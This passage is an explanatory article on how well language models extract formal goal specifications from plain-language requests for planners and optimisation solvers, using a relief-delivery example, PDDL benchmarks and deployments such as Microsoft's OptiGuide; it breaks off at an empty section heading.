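# How reliably AI systems extract goals from user requests in high-stakes planning

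## From a request to a plan

Programs for automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, take a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a desired outcome, and search for a sequence of actions that produces the outcome. Robots use them to sequence their movements, and companies use closely related optimisation software to decide which factory supplies which customer. For a long time, only specialists could use planning programs, because users had to write the desired outcome in a formal language. Now a person can type an ordinary sentence, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns it into a formal goal for the planning program. If that goal is wrong, the person gets the wrong result even when every later step goes perfectly.

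The *request* is what the person says or writes. The *intent* is what the person wants achieved, including any unstated conditions. The *goal specification* is the formal statement of goals, constraints and objective that the planning program receives, and *goal extraction* is the step that produces it from the request. The *planner* is the program that searches for a plan satisfying the specification. In optimisation, where the task is to find the best arrangement under a set of constraints, this program is called a solver. The planner also needs a *domain model*, a formal description of the objects, facts and actions it can use. A *valid plan* is one in which every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state of the modelled world satisfies the goal specification, whether or not the plan achieves the person's intent.

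In a hypothetical case, a relief coordinator has twelve medical pallets at Alder and types that they must go to Cedar "before the storm, and keep the cost down". The storm will close Cedar at 18:00. A direct flight costs 40,000 and arrives at 16:00; a route through Birch costs 15,000 and arrives at 21:00. If the language model includes the deadline in the specification it extracts, only the direct flight qualifies, and the planner returns it. If the model drops the deadline but keeps the destination and the preference for low cost, both routes qualify, and the planner chooses Birch because it is 25,000 cheaper. The pallets then arrive three hours after Cedar has closed, even though the planner correctly solved the problem it was given.

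The example assumes a domain model that includes routes, prices and travel times but not weather. If the domain model also recorded that Cedar accepts no arrivals after 18:00, the planner would reject Birch even if the goal omitted the deadline. So a fact missing from the goal causes harm when the domain model lacks it too. People who use such a system seldom know which facts its domain model includes.

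### The goal in PDDL

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) defines the two parts of a PDDL task as a domain, D = ⟨T, 𝒫, A⟩, and a problem, P = ⟨O, I, G⟩. The domain contains what all problems of a kind share: the object types T (truck, plane, package), the predicates 𝒫, which are statements that can be true or false of objects, and the actions A. The problem describes a particular case through its objects O, initial state I and goal G. Each action has a precondition and an effect. For instance, loading package p1 into truck t1 at location l1 requires both to be at l1, and its effect is that p1 is in t1 and no longer at l1. A plan is a sequence of actions that the planner can apply in order, starting from I and ending in a state where G is true. The domain model consists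 of D, O and I, while G belongs to the goal specification.

For the pallets, a correct goal specification could look like this:

```
(:goal (and
  (at medical-pallets cedar)
  (< (arrival-hour medical-pallets) 18)
))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The first line opens the goal, and the word `and` makes every condition in it compulsory. The second line requires the pallets, treated as one load, to be at Cedar when the plan ends. The third requires their hour of arrival to be less than 18, which needs a version of PDDL that handles numbers and a domain model in which transport actions record when the load arrives. The last line is an objective rather than a condition. Among plans that satisfy the goal, the planner should prefer the one with the lowest total cost.

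Very little of this is copied word for word from the request. "Before the storm" contains no number, so the language model, or software around it, has to get the 18 from a forecast. "Keep the cost down" has become a goal of minimising cost, although the coordinator may only have meant that the budget is tight. If somebody deletes the third line, the rest is still valid PDDL, so a syntax checker won't detect the missing condition.

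In optimisation software, the specification has the same ingredients but is written as a mathematical program, which consists of quantities to choose, constraints on those quantities and a function to minimise or maximise. A request usually becomes a line of code that adds a constraint or changes a cost.

### Why the language model translates and the planner plans

The pipeline has four stages. A person states the request, a language model extracts a goal specification from it, a planner finds a plan for that specification, and people or machines carry the plan out. The language model could write the plan itself, but two projects from 2023 show why designers use a separate planner.

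Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, tested variants of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on goal extraction alone. They gave the models a PDDL domain, one worked example and an English instruction, and asked for the PDDL goal. Some tasks came from Blocksworld, a textbook domain in which a robot stacks coloured blocks, and others from a simulated household. The extracted goals passed the strict test 98.67% of the time when the instruction described the stacks completely, and 100% of the time for fully explicit household instructions. When the same models had to produce the plans themselves in preliminary trials, their success rate was zero on most tasks.

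The translation still had some odd weaknesses. Success fell to about 52% on equally explicit Blocksworld instructions that listed some stacks from bottom to top and others from top to bottom, because the model put the blocks in the wrong order when a stack was listed from the top. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a household that had none, the model declared two new oranges and wrote a goal about them. When asked to put one book next to another, it sometimes wrote a goal that moved both, unless the instruction added that the second must stay put. Xie and colleagues concede that this last goal is technically correct. It resembles the Birch route on a small, harmless scale, because it matches the wording of the request but may still annoy the person who made it.

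At about the same time, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a complete pipeline, *LLM+P*. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new task, GPT-4 receives a description in English, along with one example description and its PDDL, and writes the problem file, including the initial state. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English. Liu and colleagues compared this pipeline with GPT-4 planning alone on seven robot domains of 20 tasks each. In Blocksworld, the pipeline found an optimal plan in 90% of tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4 alone. In a domain about moving crates with hoists, the figures were 85% and 0%. Neither approach solved any tasks in a domain about painting floor tiles. Without the example, the pipeline scored zero in all seven domains.

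In a demonstration on a real robot, the planner found a lower-cost plan than GPT-4 did on its own. The robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 wrote a goal with two conditions and the same cost-minimising line as in the pallet example. By comparing total distances, the planner found that the robot should carry the bottle along, put it down, deal with the can on the way and pick the bottle up again, at a cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan was to take the bottle to the pantry and come back for the can, at a cost of 31.

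Most of the pipeline's failures came from faulty problem files. Typically GPT-4 had left out a fact about the initial state, such as which tiles are neighbours, which made the problem unsolvable. That kind of mistake is easy to notice because no plan comes back. A dropped deadline is harder to notice because it makes the problem easier, and the planner still returns a plan. NL2Plan, in which the language model writes the domain as well as the problem, produced failures of both kinds. It solved 10 of 15 tasks, while a language model reasoning step by step on its own solved 2. NL2Plan reported that two of its five failed tasks had no plan, but gave no such warning for the other three.

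One reason in 2023 for dividing the labour between language models and planners was that language models planned badly, but that reason has weakened. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) describes a prompting method with which language models outdid earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks, without a planner. Other reasons do not depend on how good the models are. Liu and colleagues point out that many planners are sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is logically correct for the specification and that they will find a plan if one exists, given enough time. A language model offers no such guarantee, even when it is usually right. Solvers can handle large inputs too. At Microsoft, a commercial solver works through a server-allocation problem with about 500 megabytes of input data every hour. A company can also keep its data inside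 the solver and the database and send the language model only the question.

Another reason to use a pipeline, and perhaps the most useful one for reliability, is that it produces a separate written goal that somebody can read before planning begins. A language model that goes straight from request to plan can produce the plan without writing down how it interpreted the request.

### Two meanings of "black box"

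People complain that systems of this kind are black boxes, and the complaint runs together two problems with very different remedies.

Nobody can follow the reasoning inside the language model, which made it hard for Xie and colleagues to explain the failures they saw. They had access to GPT-3.5 only through its inputs and outputs, so they tested it with indirect questions. To see whether the model understood the domain, they asked which objects were present or whether one block was on another. To see whether it had worked out the right goal but made mistakes in PDDL, they asked for the same goal as a Python list. In Blocksworld the model answered questions about the predicates correctly only about 40 to 60% of the time, even though many of its goals were right, so they suspected that it was relying on the worked example without really understanding what the predicates meant. They acknowledged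 that such tests cannot settle where an error arises. Examining the model's internal reasoning is still a research problem, which a relief coordinator cannot solve.

The other problem is in the design of the interface, which never shows the user the goal the system extracted. In the pallet case, one line on the screen would be enough: "Deliver 12 pallets to Cedar at lowest cost. No deadline." A coordinator who reads that line before the planner runs can correct the specification in seconds without knowing how a neural network produced it. Xie and colleagues noted that people can interpret a PDDL goal and check it before a planner acts. Gestrin and colleagues go further. Their system lets the user inspect and correct every intermediate product, and it writes a plain-English comment beside each part of the goal, for example that the Paris packages go to London.

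Most people who run a warehouse can't read raw PDDL, so showing them the goal means translating it back into English, and that second translation can be wrong too. A missing line is also harder to spot than a wrong one. These are ordinary problems of design and attention, and developers can work on them today without understanding the language model's internals.

### Language interfaces in use

A planning task is high-stakes when a wrong plan does serious harm and is hard to reverse, and when there is little time to check it. The pallet delivery meets all three conditions. Once the pallets are on the way to Birch, the 16:00 arrival can't be recovered, even if someone notices the mistake. Lack of time is a large part of why people type a sentence instead of briefing a specialist, but it also removes the hour in which the specialist would have asked about the storm. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues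 (2025) built a logistics agent that asks the user when its confidence is low. In *Foundation Models for Logistics*, they warn that standard pipelines act on their first interpretation of a request without telling the user.

It is harder to establish how far organisations already trust such interfaces, but Microsoft has documented one deployment in some detail. Its cloud business, Azure, runs more than 400 data centres, and optimisation software called the Intelligent Fulfillment Service decides which supplier's servers go to which data centre and when. OptiGuide is a language-model assistant built on top of that software. In an account for INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Microsoft says it designed OptiGuide in early 2023 and deployed it a few months later. It reports that the average wait for an answer to a question about the plan fell from 2.5 days to near real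 time. Microsoft Research's *OptiGuide* (2025), the project's web page, also lists answering "what if" questions as a use in production.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes how OptiGuide works, using a coffee company as an example. An employee asks what would happen if the company prohibited shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. The software gives GPT-4 similar questions with their correct code, and GPT-4 writes one new constraint that sets the quantity on that route to zero. A component called the safeguard checks the code and, if it is invalid, starts another attempt or reports an error. The solver then recomputes the plan, and GPT-4 explains the difference in English. Users can choose whether OptiGuide displays the intermediate steps, and so whether they see the goal it extracted.

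On five test scenarios, GPT-4 reached 93% accuracy when the worked examples resembled the question, and at best 84% when they came from other kinds of question. Li and colleagues list ambiguous questions among the system's limitations. "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?" has at least three readings, because "earlier" may count from today, from the planned date or from the deadline. They also saw GPT-4 write code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because it had matched the wrong name. The safeguard can't catch such code, because it is valid in every respect that a program can test without knowing what the user meant.

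*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the deployed OptiGuide system, still on GPT-4, had an accuracy of around 90%. That figure would be alarming for software that dispatched aircraft by itself, but OptiGuide is used in a lower-risk way. The language model makes a small change to an optimisation model that experts wrote, and the resulting plan is used only for comparison with the existing one. Staff who know the business oversee the fulfilment plan, and the interface shows them which types of question it supports. If GPT-4 misreads a question, the immediate result is a wrong answer on a screen, which could still lead someone to make a bad decision but does not affect deliveries unless a person acts on it.

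Simchi-Levi and colleagues are much more cautious about the ambitious version, in which a user describes a whole problem in plain language and the language model writes the entire mathematical model. In their experience, it could model simple supply chains but could not reliably model a complex industrial one, and they write that the tools to validate a complete generated model do not yet exist. Microsoft's history suggests why this is difficult. When its engineers replaced the old spreadsheets, they first had to work out with the staff what the plans were supposed to achieve, and they uncovered many constraints and objectives that nobody had written down. OptiGuide relies on the results of that work every time it answers a question, whereas a system that takes its goal from one typed sentence starts without them.

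Armed forces are moving in the same direction, though the public record about them is thinner. Defense One (2025) reported on a contract for Thunderforge, a planning system that uses language models and simulations. The US military's Defense Innovation Unit intends it for two regional commands, and its purposes include "theater-wide resource allocation". The US Army has also tested an experimental planning platform called COA-GPT at an exercise that ran until 29 July 2026. Its program manager, Amar Marathe, calls communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle in a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service (*Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*). To address this, the team is testing a shared map that officers can draw on instead of describing everything in words. COA-GPT is a research testbed, not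 a logistics planner in service, and the release gives no figure for how often it interprets intent correctly.

Li and colleagues report wrong code but no loss that followed from it, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe no losses either. Both findings call for some caution, because each group includes the people who built the system and because this kind of error is hard to spot in the records. If a shipment goes by the cheap route and arrives too late, the records suggest a poor decision or bad luck with the weather. Nobody can tell that the deadline was left out of the extracted goal unless someone has kept that goal with the original request.

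## Why a valid plan can solve the wrong problem

The case for putting a planner behind a language model rests on a short argument, which designers seldom write out in full:

1. The planner is sound, so any plan it returns is valid for the goal specification it received.
2. The goal specification expresses the person's intent.
3. Therefore the plan serves the person who made the request.

If both premises are true and the domain model is accurate, the conclusion follows. For a given algorithm, researchers can prove the premise about the planner. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had language models write solver programs for 100 problems in areas such as scheduling, packing and routing. They regard the solver as sound, so when a solver-backed program gives a wrong answer, they look for the mistake in the language model's encoding of the problem.

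Such a proof has no bearing on the premise about intent. It starts from the specification, and the planner never receives the request. Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for translating English into PDDL, give the standard definition behind the guarantee. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and a goal *g* is also a set of facts. The goal states are all the states that contain every fact in *g*:

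S_g = {s : g ⊆ s}

A valid plan may end in any state in S_g. Suppose the language model leaves out part of the goal, so the planner receives a smaller set g′ ⊂ g. Every state that contains all of g also contains all of g′, so S_g ⊆ S_g′, and every plan for the full goal is also a plan for the reduced goal. The same reasoning applies to the deadline in the pallet example, even though it is a numerical condition, because any plan that gets the pallets to Cedar before 18:00 also gets them to Cedar. Leaving out part of the goal therefore cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

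A better planner doesn't help, and in one respect it makes things worse. A crude program that returned any plan reaching Cedar might have chosen the direct flight by luck. An optimal planner always returns the cheapest plan that meets the specification, so it will send the pallets through Birch whenever the specification omits the deadline.

### A ladder of tests

Developers can test a specification in several ways before anyone acts on the plan. The tests below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

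| Test | What a pass establishes | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is grammatical PDDL | A predicate that the domain model lacks |
| Vocabulary | The specification uses only declared objects and known predicates, with arguments of the right number and type | A goal that no sequence of actions can reach |
| Solvability | A planner returns a plan | A planner bug that puts an impossible step in the plan |
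| Validation | Every action is possible when its turn comes, and the goal is true at the end | A goal that differs from the request |
| Equivalence to a reference | The specification describes the same planning problem as an expert's | A condition that the expert left out too |
| Match with intent | The goal covers everything the person wants | A mistake in the domain model, such as an old timetable |

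*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that moves up this list one check at a time. Software parses the problem file, compares its vocabulary with the domain, runs a planner and passes the plan to VAL, a widely used validator. A language model then judges whether the file matches the description. The researchers test for equivalence only afterwards, when they score the results, because in real use there would be no reference to compare with.

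A validator, such as the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), replays the plan inside the domain model and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches the extracted goal. It doesn't check whether that goal matches the user's request. Zuo and colleagues point out that a language model can therefore write valid PDDL that has nothing to do with the user's instructions and still pass. In an extreme case, the model writes that the pallets must be at Alder, where they already are, so a plan with no actions is valid.

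The pallet specification without its deadline passes every test up to and including validation. It fails only when somebody compares it with a reference that includes the 18:00 deadline, because pallets arriving at 21:00 would satisfy the specification's goal but not the reference's.

Even if the extracted goal is equivalent to the reference, the plan may not serve the coordinator. Suppose the medicines must stay cold, but the coordinator never mentioned it. An expert who writes the reference from the typed sentence will also leave out refrigeration. The extracted goal can then match the reference and still allow a plan that lets the medicines spoil.

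### How Planetarium compares two goals

Comparing two specifications is harder than it looks, because there are many ways to write the same goal. Take a table with exactly two blocks on it, b1 and b2, and a robot arm that can hold one block at a time. These two goals look different:

```
(:goal (on b1 b2))

(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on-table b2) (clear b1) (arm-empty)))
```

Both goals describe the same final arrangement, but a line-by-line comparison would count them as different because one lists a single fact and the other lists four. If b1 is on b2 and there are no other blocks, then b2 must be on the table, nothing can be on top of b1, and the arm must be empty.

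Zuo and colleagues define two problems with the same actions as equivalent if a one-to-one matching of their facts turns the initial state of one into the initial state of the other, and the goal states of one into the goal states of the other. The goals can list different facts, as long as they pick out the same states.

Their algorithm tests this by first building two graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges), one for the initial state and one for the goal. Each block and each fact gets a node. An edge connects each fact to every block it mentions, and its label gives the predicate, the block's position in the fact and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. For example, the fact `(on b1 b2)` becomes a node with an edge to b1, whose label includes "first", and an edge to b2, whose label includes "second". The two goals above produce one graph with a single fact node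 and another with four.

Two problems can't be equivalent if they have different numbers of objects or if their initial graphs have different structures, and they are equivalent if their complete graphs already match. The pair above meets none of these conditions, so the algorithm goes on to a step that Zuo and colleagues call *fullySpecify*, which adds every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states. In the shorter goal, b1 and b2 already form a tower and there is no third block to extend it, so the step adds that b1 is clear and b2 is on the table. Since both blocks now have a place, it also adds that the arm is empty. The two goal graphs now contain the same four facts.

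Finally, the algorithm joins each goal graph to the graph of its initial state and checks whether the two combined graphs are isomorphic, meaning that their nodes can be matched one to one with every edge and label preserved. They are isomorphic here, so the algorithm returns "equivalent".

If a third block, b3, is on the table, the same two PDDL goals are no longer equivalent. The shorter goal allows b3 to be on b1, under b2 or in the robot's arm, and the longer goal allows none of these. Whether the goals are equivalent therefore depends on the whole problem.

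The algorithm has a second mode for requests that don't specify which blocks to use, such as "make a tower of height 3". It compares the initial graphs with each other and the goal graphs with each other, without joining initial graphs to goal graphs, so any three blocks can form the tower.

The test can miss swapped objects because the nodes have no names and the algorithm compares only structure. If both blocks start on the table, swapping b1 and b2 leaves the initial state unchanged but turns the goal "b1 on b2" into "b2 on b1". The two problems are equivalent under the published definition, even though a person who asked for one tower would get the other. Language models do make this kind of mistake. GPT-3.5, for example, reversed stacks in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Consistently swapping two towns in a logistics file would also leave the graph unchanged, and the plan would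 send lorries to the wrong town.

The larger obstacle to using the algorithm outside a benchmark is that it needs a second specification that is known to be correct. A coordinator who already had that specification could give it to the planner without using the language model.

It also needs code written for each domain. Zuo and colleagues wrote the rules for *fullySpecify* by hand for three textbook domains. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, one rule is that if the goal specifies a room for every ball, any gripper it doesn't mention must be free. In Floor Tile, where robots paint a floor, the researchers first simplified the domain so that painted tiles and other robots no longer block a robot's path. It is hard to replace such rules with a general method. To establish that the arm must be empty, a program would have to show that no plan reaches the goal with a block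 in the arm, which is itself a planning problem. The rules also cover only a basic subset of PDDL without numbers or time, so they can't handle the 18:00 deadline.

Rosa and colleagues use a simpler comparison for other domains, including some with numbers and durations. Their program checks whether renaming objects can make the declared objects, initial facts, goal facts and objective all match. This works in more domains, but it doesn't add implied facts, so it would treat the two block goals above as different. A language model can therefore score low on such a test because it wrote the right goal in another form.

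### Too tight, too loose, or both

In optimisation, it helps to compare the set of solutions that the right model allows (S) with the set that the extracted model allows (S′). Wang, Song and colleagues use this comparison to explain the wrong answers in their experiments, and it also shows what the user would see in each case.

We can add a third route to the pallet example, through Elm, which costs 30,000 and arrives at 17:00. With the 18:00 deadline, S contains the direct flight and the Elm route, and the solver returns Elm because it is 10,000 cheaper.

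Suppose the language model sets the deadline at 17:00, perhaps to leave an hour for unloading. Elm no longer arrives before the deadline, so S′ contains only the direct flight, and the planning model is too tight (S′ ⊂ S). The coordinator sees a plan labelled optimal and the pallets arrive on time, so nobody is likely to notice that the organisation paid 10,000 more than it needed to. If the language model sets the right deadline but turns "keep the cost down" into a cap of 35,000, S′ contains only Elm, and the plan is right despite the error. With a cap of 25,000, no route qualifies, and the coordinator gets a message that there is no solution.

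*SemOPT* (2026), a method for repairing extracted optimisation models, groups infeasibility with crashes as errors that running the program exposes. It reserves the term "semantic error" for a model that runs and returns a value but doesn't match the intent. The division is useful, but when a model is infeasible, the extraction may have been too strict or the request may really be impossible. A coordinator who assumes the extraction was too strict could relax a deadline that matters.

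Dropping the deadline makes the model too loose (S ⊂ S′). All three routes now qualify, and the solver returns Birch at 15,000. The coordinator again sees a plan labelled optimal, and this time the price is attractive. That is no accident. The lowest cost in a set can only stay the same or fall when the set grows, so

min cost over S′ ≤ min cost over S whenever S ⊆ S′.

A missing constraint can lower a plan's reported cost but not raise it, so the plan may look cheaper than the best plan that would meet the person's needs. Someone who judges the plan by its price then has a reason to approve it.

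Wang, Song and colleagues explain how this happens with long problem descriptions. If a language model encodes only seven of nine constraints, the solver finds the best answer to the seven-constraint problem and reports it as optimal. Their system normally sends error messages back to the language model for repair, but the missing constraints produce no error message. The researchers found the mistake afterwards using a reference model, whereas a user would have had only the solver's report that the answer was optimal.

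The sets can also partly overlap, with each containing solutions the other lacks. If the language model drops the deadline and adds the cap of 35,000, S′ contains Elm and Birch, while S contains Elm and the direct flight. The solver returns Birch, and the pallets are late. If the Birch route were closed, the solver would return Elm, which is correct, even though the formal model would still be faulty. The reported cost can't be used to detect the error when the sets partly overlap, because it may be higher or lower than the correct cost.

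Wang, Song and colleagues tested three language models on a problem about a buyer who has to collect goods from several cities and may skip any city where nothing is worth buying. Two of the three wrote a constraint that forced a tour through every city, apparently because the problem resembled the better-known travelling salesman problem. This constraint wrongly ruled out plans that skipped a city. The researchers attribute about half of the failures on this problem to the unnecessary tour and half to constraints on the purchases that were too weak.

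For each language model, at least 83.8% of the wrong answers from its Python solver programs were solutions that the reference rejected, rather than acceptable solutions with a poor score. This suggests that the more dangerous error, returning an unacceptable plan, is also the more common one, but the figure overstates how common it is. In a kidney exchange problem, all three language models marked an unmatched pair by pointing it to itself. The reference didn't accept that notation, so the rejected exchanges may have been valid. The researchers attributed 36% of the rejections they audited by hand to mismatches like this between the program's output format and the reference.

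*OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in extracted optimisation models, has separate labels for constraints that are too strong, constraints that are too weak, and missing business rules that a company takes for granted. It also covers mistakes in the objective, which a comparison of solution sets would miss. If the language model kept the 18:00 deadline but minimised arrival time instead of cost, S′ would equal S, but the solver would return the direct flight instead of Elm.

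### The right number from the wrong model

Real problems have too many solutions to list, so testers usually run the extracted model and the reference on the same data and count the extracted model as correct if the optimal values match. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of how this can go wrong.

A manufacturer makes *x* sedans and *y* SUVs. A sedan takes one hour of labour and an SUV takes two. With 80 hours available, and revenue of 20 per sedan and 50 per SUV, the right model is:

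```
maximise    20x + 50y
subject to  x + 2y ≤ 80,   x ≥ 0,   y ≥ 0
```

The best choice is 40 SUVs, for revenue of 2,000. Now suppose the language model adds a constraint that nobody asked for, x + y ≤ 40. Forty SUVs satisfy it exactly, so the answer is still 2,000 and the extracted model passes the test. With 200 hours of labour, the right model makes 100 SUVs for 5,000, while the faulty one stays at 40 SUVs and 2,000. (The paper sets the revenue per sedan at 30, but then the right model would make 80 sedans for 2,400, and the two answers would differ from the start. A revenue of 20 gives the coincidence that the example needs.)

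In another example, a planner has to open facilities within a budget so that every district has full coverage. There is no real objective, and any solution that satisfies the constraints gets the value 0. The language model's formulation requires coverage of 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose one facility covers 60% of a district, a more expensive one covers all of it, and the budget is enough for either. The correct and faulty formulations both return 0, but the faulty one may open the facility that leaves 40% of the district without service. The two thresholds would have the same effect if each facility covered a district completely or not at all.

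The last example uses the cars again, but with only 10 hours of labour. The right model requires at least 20 sedans, and the extracted model requires 5 sedans and 7 SUVs, which would take 19 hours. Neither requirement can be met, so both runs end without a value and the tester has nothing to compare.

All three examples test the models on only one set of data, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a correct model has to be right for every set of data it may receive. In the pallet example, if the language model sets the deadline at 20:00 instead of 18:00, today's plan is still Elm, because none of the three routes arrives between those hours. The error will matter on the first day that a cheap route arrives at 19:00. Testing on more data has limits. When the researchers used random data, infeasibility prevented them from comparing values for more than 60% of the models, and the verdict changed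 with the data for 5.89% of the remaining pairs.

ORGEval compares the structure of the models instead. It turns each model into a graph with a node for every variable and constraint, and labels the edges with the coefficients. It then gives each node a colour based on its own numbers, recolours it repeatedly according to its neighbours, and compares the final colours in the two graphs. This procedure, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, is fast, but it can give two different graphs the same colours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the nodes that share a colour belong to unconnected copies of the same group. Every reference in their test set meets that condition.

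ORGEval gave the same verdicts for all five random sets of data tested, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. ORGEval allows a model to differ from the reference only in the names and order of its variables and constraints, so it rejects some correct models. If a language model wrote 2x + 4y ≤ 160 instead of x + 2y ≤ 80, the solutions would be the same, but the formulation would fail because the coefficients differ. Comparing optimal values has the opposite problem of accepting some wrong models. Both methods need a reference model, so published error rates come mostly from benchmarks, where someone has already written the correct answer.

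## Errors in translating clear requests

Suppose the relief coordinator writes that twelve pallets must reach Cedar by 18:00 at the lowest possible cost. The request leaves nothing to guess, so any error in the goal specification comes from the translation. Benchmarks for goal extraction consist mostly of requests like this one, which state nearly every necessary fact, so they measure how well language models translate clear requests.

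In 2024, Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, the English descriptions in the Planetarium benchmark and asked it to write PDDL problem files without showing it a worked example. A parser accepted 96.1% of the files and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the same planning problem as the reference. For about 70% of requests, a user would have received a plan for the wrong problem and no error message.

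### Newer models on the same test

Rosa and colleagues tested later models in 2026, on problems from Planetarium and two other collections. Each model received the domain file and an English description and wrote the complete problem file. A file counted as accepted if it passed every check in their pipeline, including one by a language model acting as critic. If it failed any check, the model received the feedback and tried again, with up to three attempts in total. Each run covered up to 60 problems, and the results below come from runs without a worked example.

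| Problems | Result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | Accepted | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Planetarium | Equivalent to the reference | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| Planetarium | Same structure as the reference | 20% | 81% | 77% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | Accepted | 42% | 100% | 93% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | Same structure as the reference | 57% | 67% | 61% |
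| Time and numbers | Accepted | 50% | 98% | 93% |
| Time and numbers | Same structure as the reference | 0% | 7% | 25% |

Planetarium scores have improved a lot since 2024, at least for the two stronger models. GPT-5.5 finished 59 problems, and all 59 files passed every check, but four described a different problem from the reference. Opus 4.7 got all 60 right, though with a sample that small, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these scores may understate what the best current systems can do.

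GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did about as well as GPT-4o, and its results depended heavily on wording. In Gripper, the domain with the ball-carrying robot, none of its files for the Planetarium descriptions passed all the checks without a worked example, and half passed with one. On Gripper problems from AutoPlanBench, another benchmark with differently worded descriptions, the pipeline accepted 84% of its files without an example. Most of the faults the critic flagged in the Planetarium files concerned where the balls started, which ball the robot was carrying and which gripper was free.

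Feedback could also make a good file worse. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files with the same structure as the reference fell from 67% in the first drafts to 57% after the repair rounds. The model had evidently responded to feedback by changing some files that already matched the reference.

### The unresolved gap on time and numbers

The pallet deadline is a numerical condition, so it belongs with the last group in the table. Rosa and colleagues used six sets of ten problems about depots, lorry drivers and planetary rovers. Half the problems involved durations and half involved numerical quantities. The pipeline accepted nearly all the files from the two stronger models, but very few of them matched the reference.

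A correct file can fail this comparison if it is written in another form, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 gets more than nine in ten of these problems wrong. For example, a file that declares a spare lorry would fail, even if every sensible plan stayed the same.

The Planetarium results show that such harmless mismatches are common. Opus 4.7 matched the reference's structure in only 77% of those problems, but all its files passed the equivalence test, so the mismatches were all differences of style. That test isn't available for the problems with time and numbers. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, one worked example raised GPT-5.5's structural score from 67% to 98%, probably because it showed the model how the reference files were laid out.

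The same remedy barely helped with time and numbers, where GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 13% with one example and Opus 4.7 fell from 25% to 22%. Some of the errors there are real. Rosa and colleagues list omitted objectives and incomplete starting values among the recurring faults, although they don't count them. Omitting the objective is a real error because every reference in this group contains one.

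The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%, a range too wide to help anyone planning deliveries with deadlines. Rosa and colleagues suggest narrowing the range by testing whether the plan found for the extracted problem also works in the reference problem, but they leave this to future work.

### Declaring the problem through tools

Language models can also build a specification without writing PDDL. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste connected two models to Unified Planning, a Python library that stores planning problems and passes them to planners. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting language models to other software.) The language model first retrieves a summary of the domain and creates an empty problem, then calls tools to declare objects, initial facts,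 goals and an objective. The library checks each declaration and rejects errors such as an undeclared object or a predicate with the wrong number of arguments. After every change, the model receives the current state of the problem. When it requests a plan, the software makes it reread the problem once before the planner starts.

The test set had 2,550 problems, split equally between Blocksworld, Rovers and Logistics, a domain in which lorries move packages within cities and aircraft move them between cities. The researchers tested Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, which they consider small models at about 120 billion parameters each. Depending on the model and domain, 98 to 100% of the extracted problems matched the reference exactly. Qwen got 6 of the 2,550 problems wrong (0.24%), and GPT-OSS got 15 (0.59%; the appendix lists 16 errors). When the same models wrote complete PDDL files, Qwen's error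 rate was 7.06% and GPT-OSS's was 5.53%. In Logistics alone, Qwen made 1 error in 850 problems with the tools and 27 without them, while GPT-OSS made 3 with the tools and 29 without.

The tools' advantage grew with problem size for GPT-OSS. Accuracy declined on longer problems when the models wrote PDDL directly, but it did not decline significantly when they used the tools. The largest problems contained more than 350 declarations.

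It is less clear which part of the interface is responsible for the accuracy. The library rejected 1,612 of the 92,845 tool calls, and 43% of those rejections stopped a change that would have made the problem differ from the reference. That suggests the checking is responsible, though Saraiva and Kirste acknowledge that they didn't isolate its effect. Working in small steps may matter less than the design suggests. The models could declare a whole problem in a single call, as GPT-OSS often did, and 1,590 of the 1,598 runs that did this were accurate.

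Working in steps seems to help more when the language model also has to write the domain model. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, compared three ways of writing domain models, using nine language models on about 100 domains. Before any corrections, 32% of the domains written in one pass were free of formal errors, compared with 61% and 65% for two methods that built them action by action. Three rounds of error messages closed most of the gap, raising the one-pass figure to 87% and the other two to about 93%.

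The faulty problems that Saraiva and Kirste list all have errors in the objects or the initial state, and none has a wrong goal. A logistics company would normally take the positions of its lorries and pallets from a database and ask the language model only for the goal. Benchmarks that require the whole problem file may therefore overstate the errors such a company would see, if its users state their goals as plainly as they are stated in the benchmarks.

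### Descriptions generated from the answers

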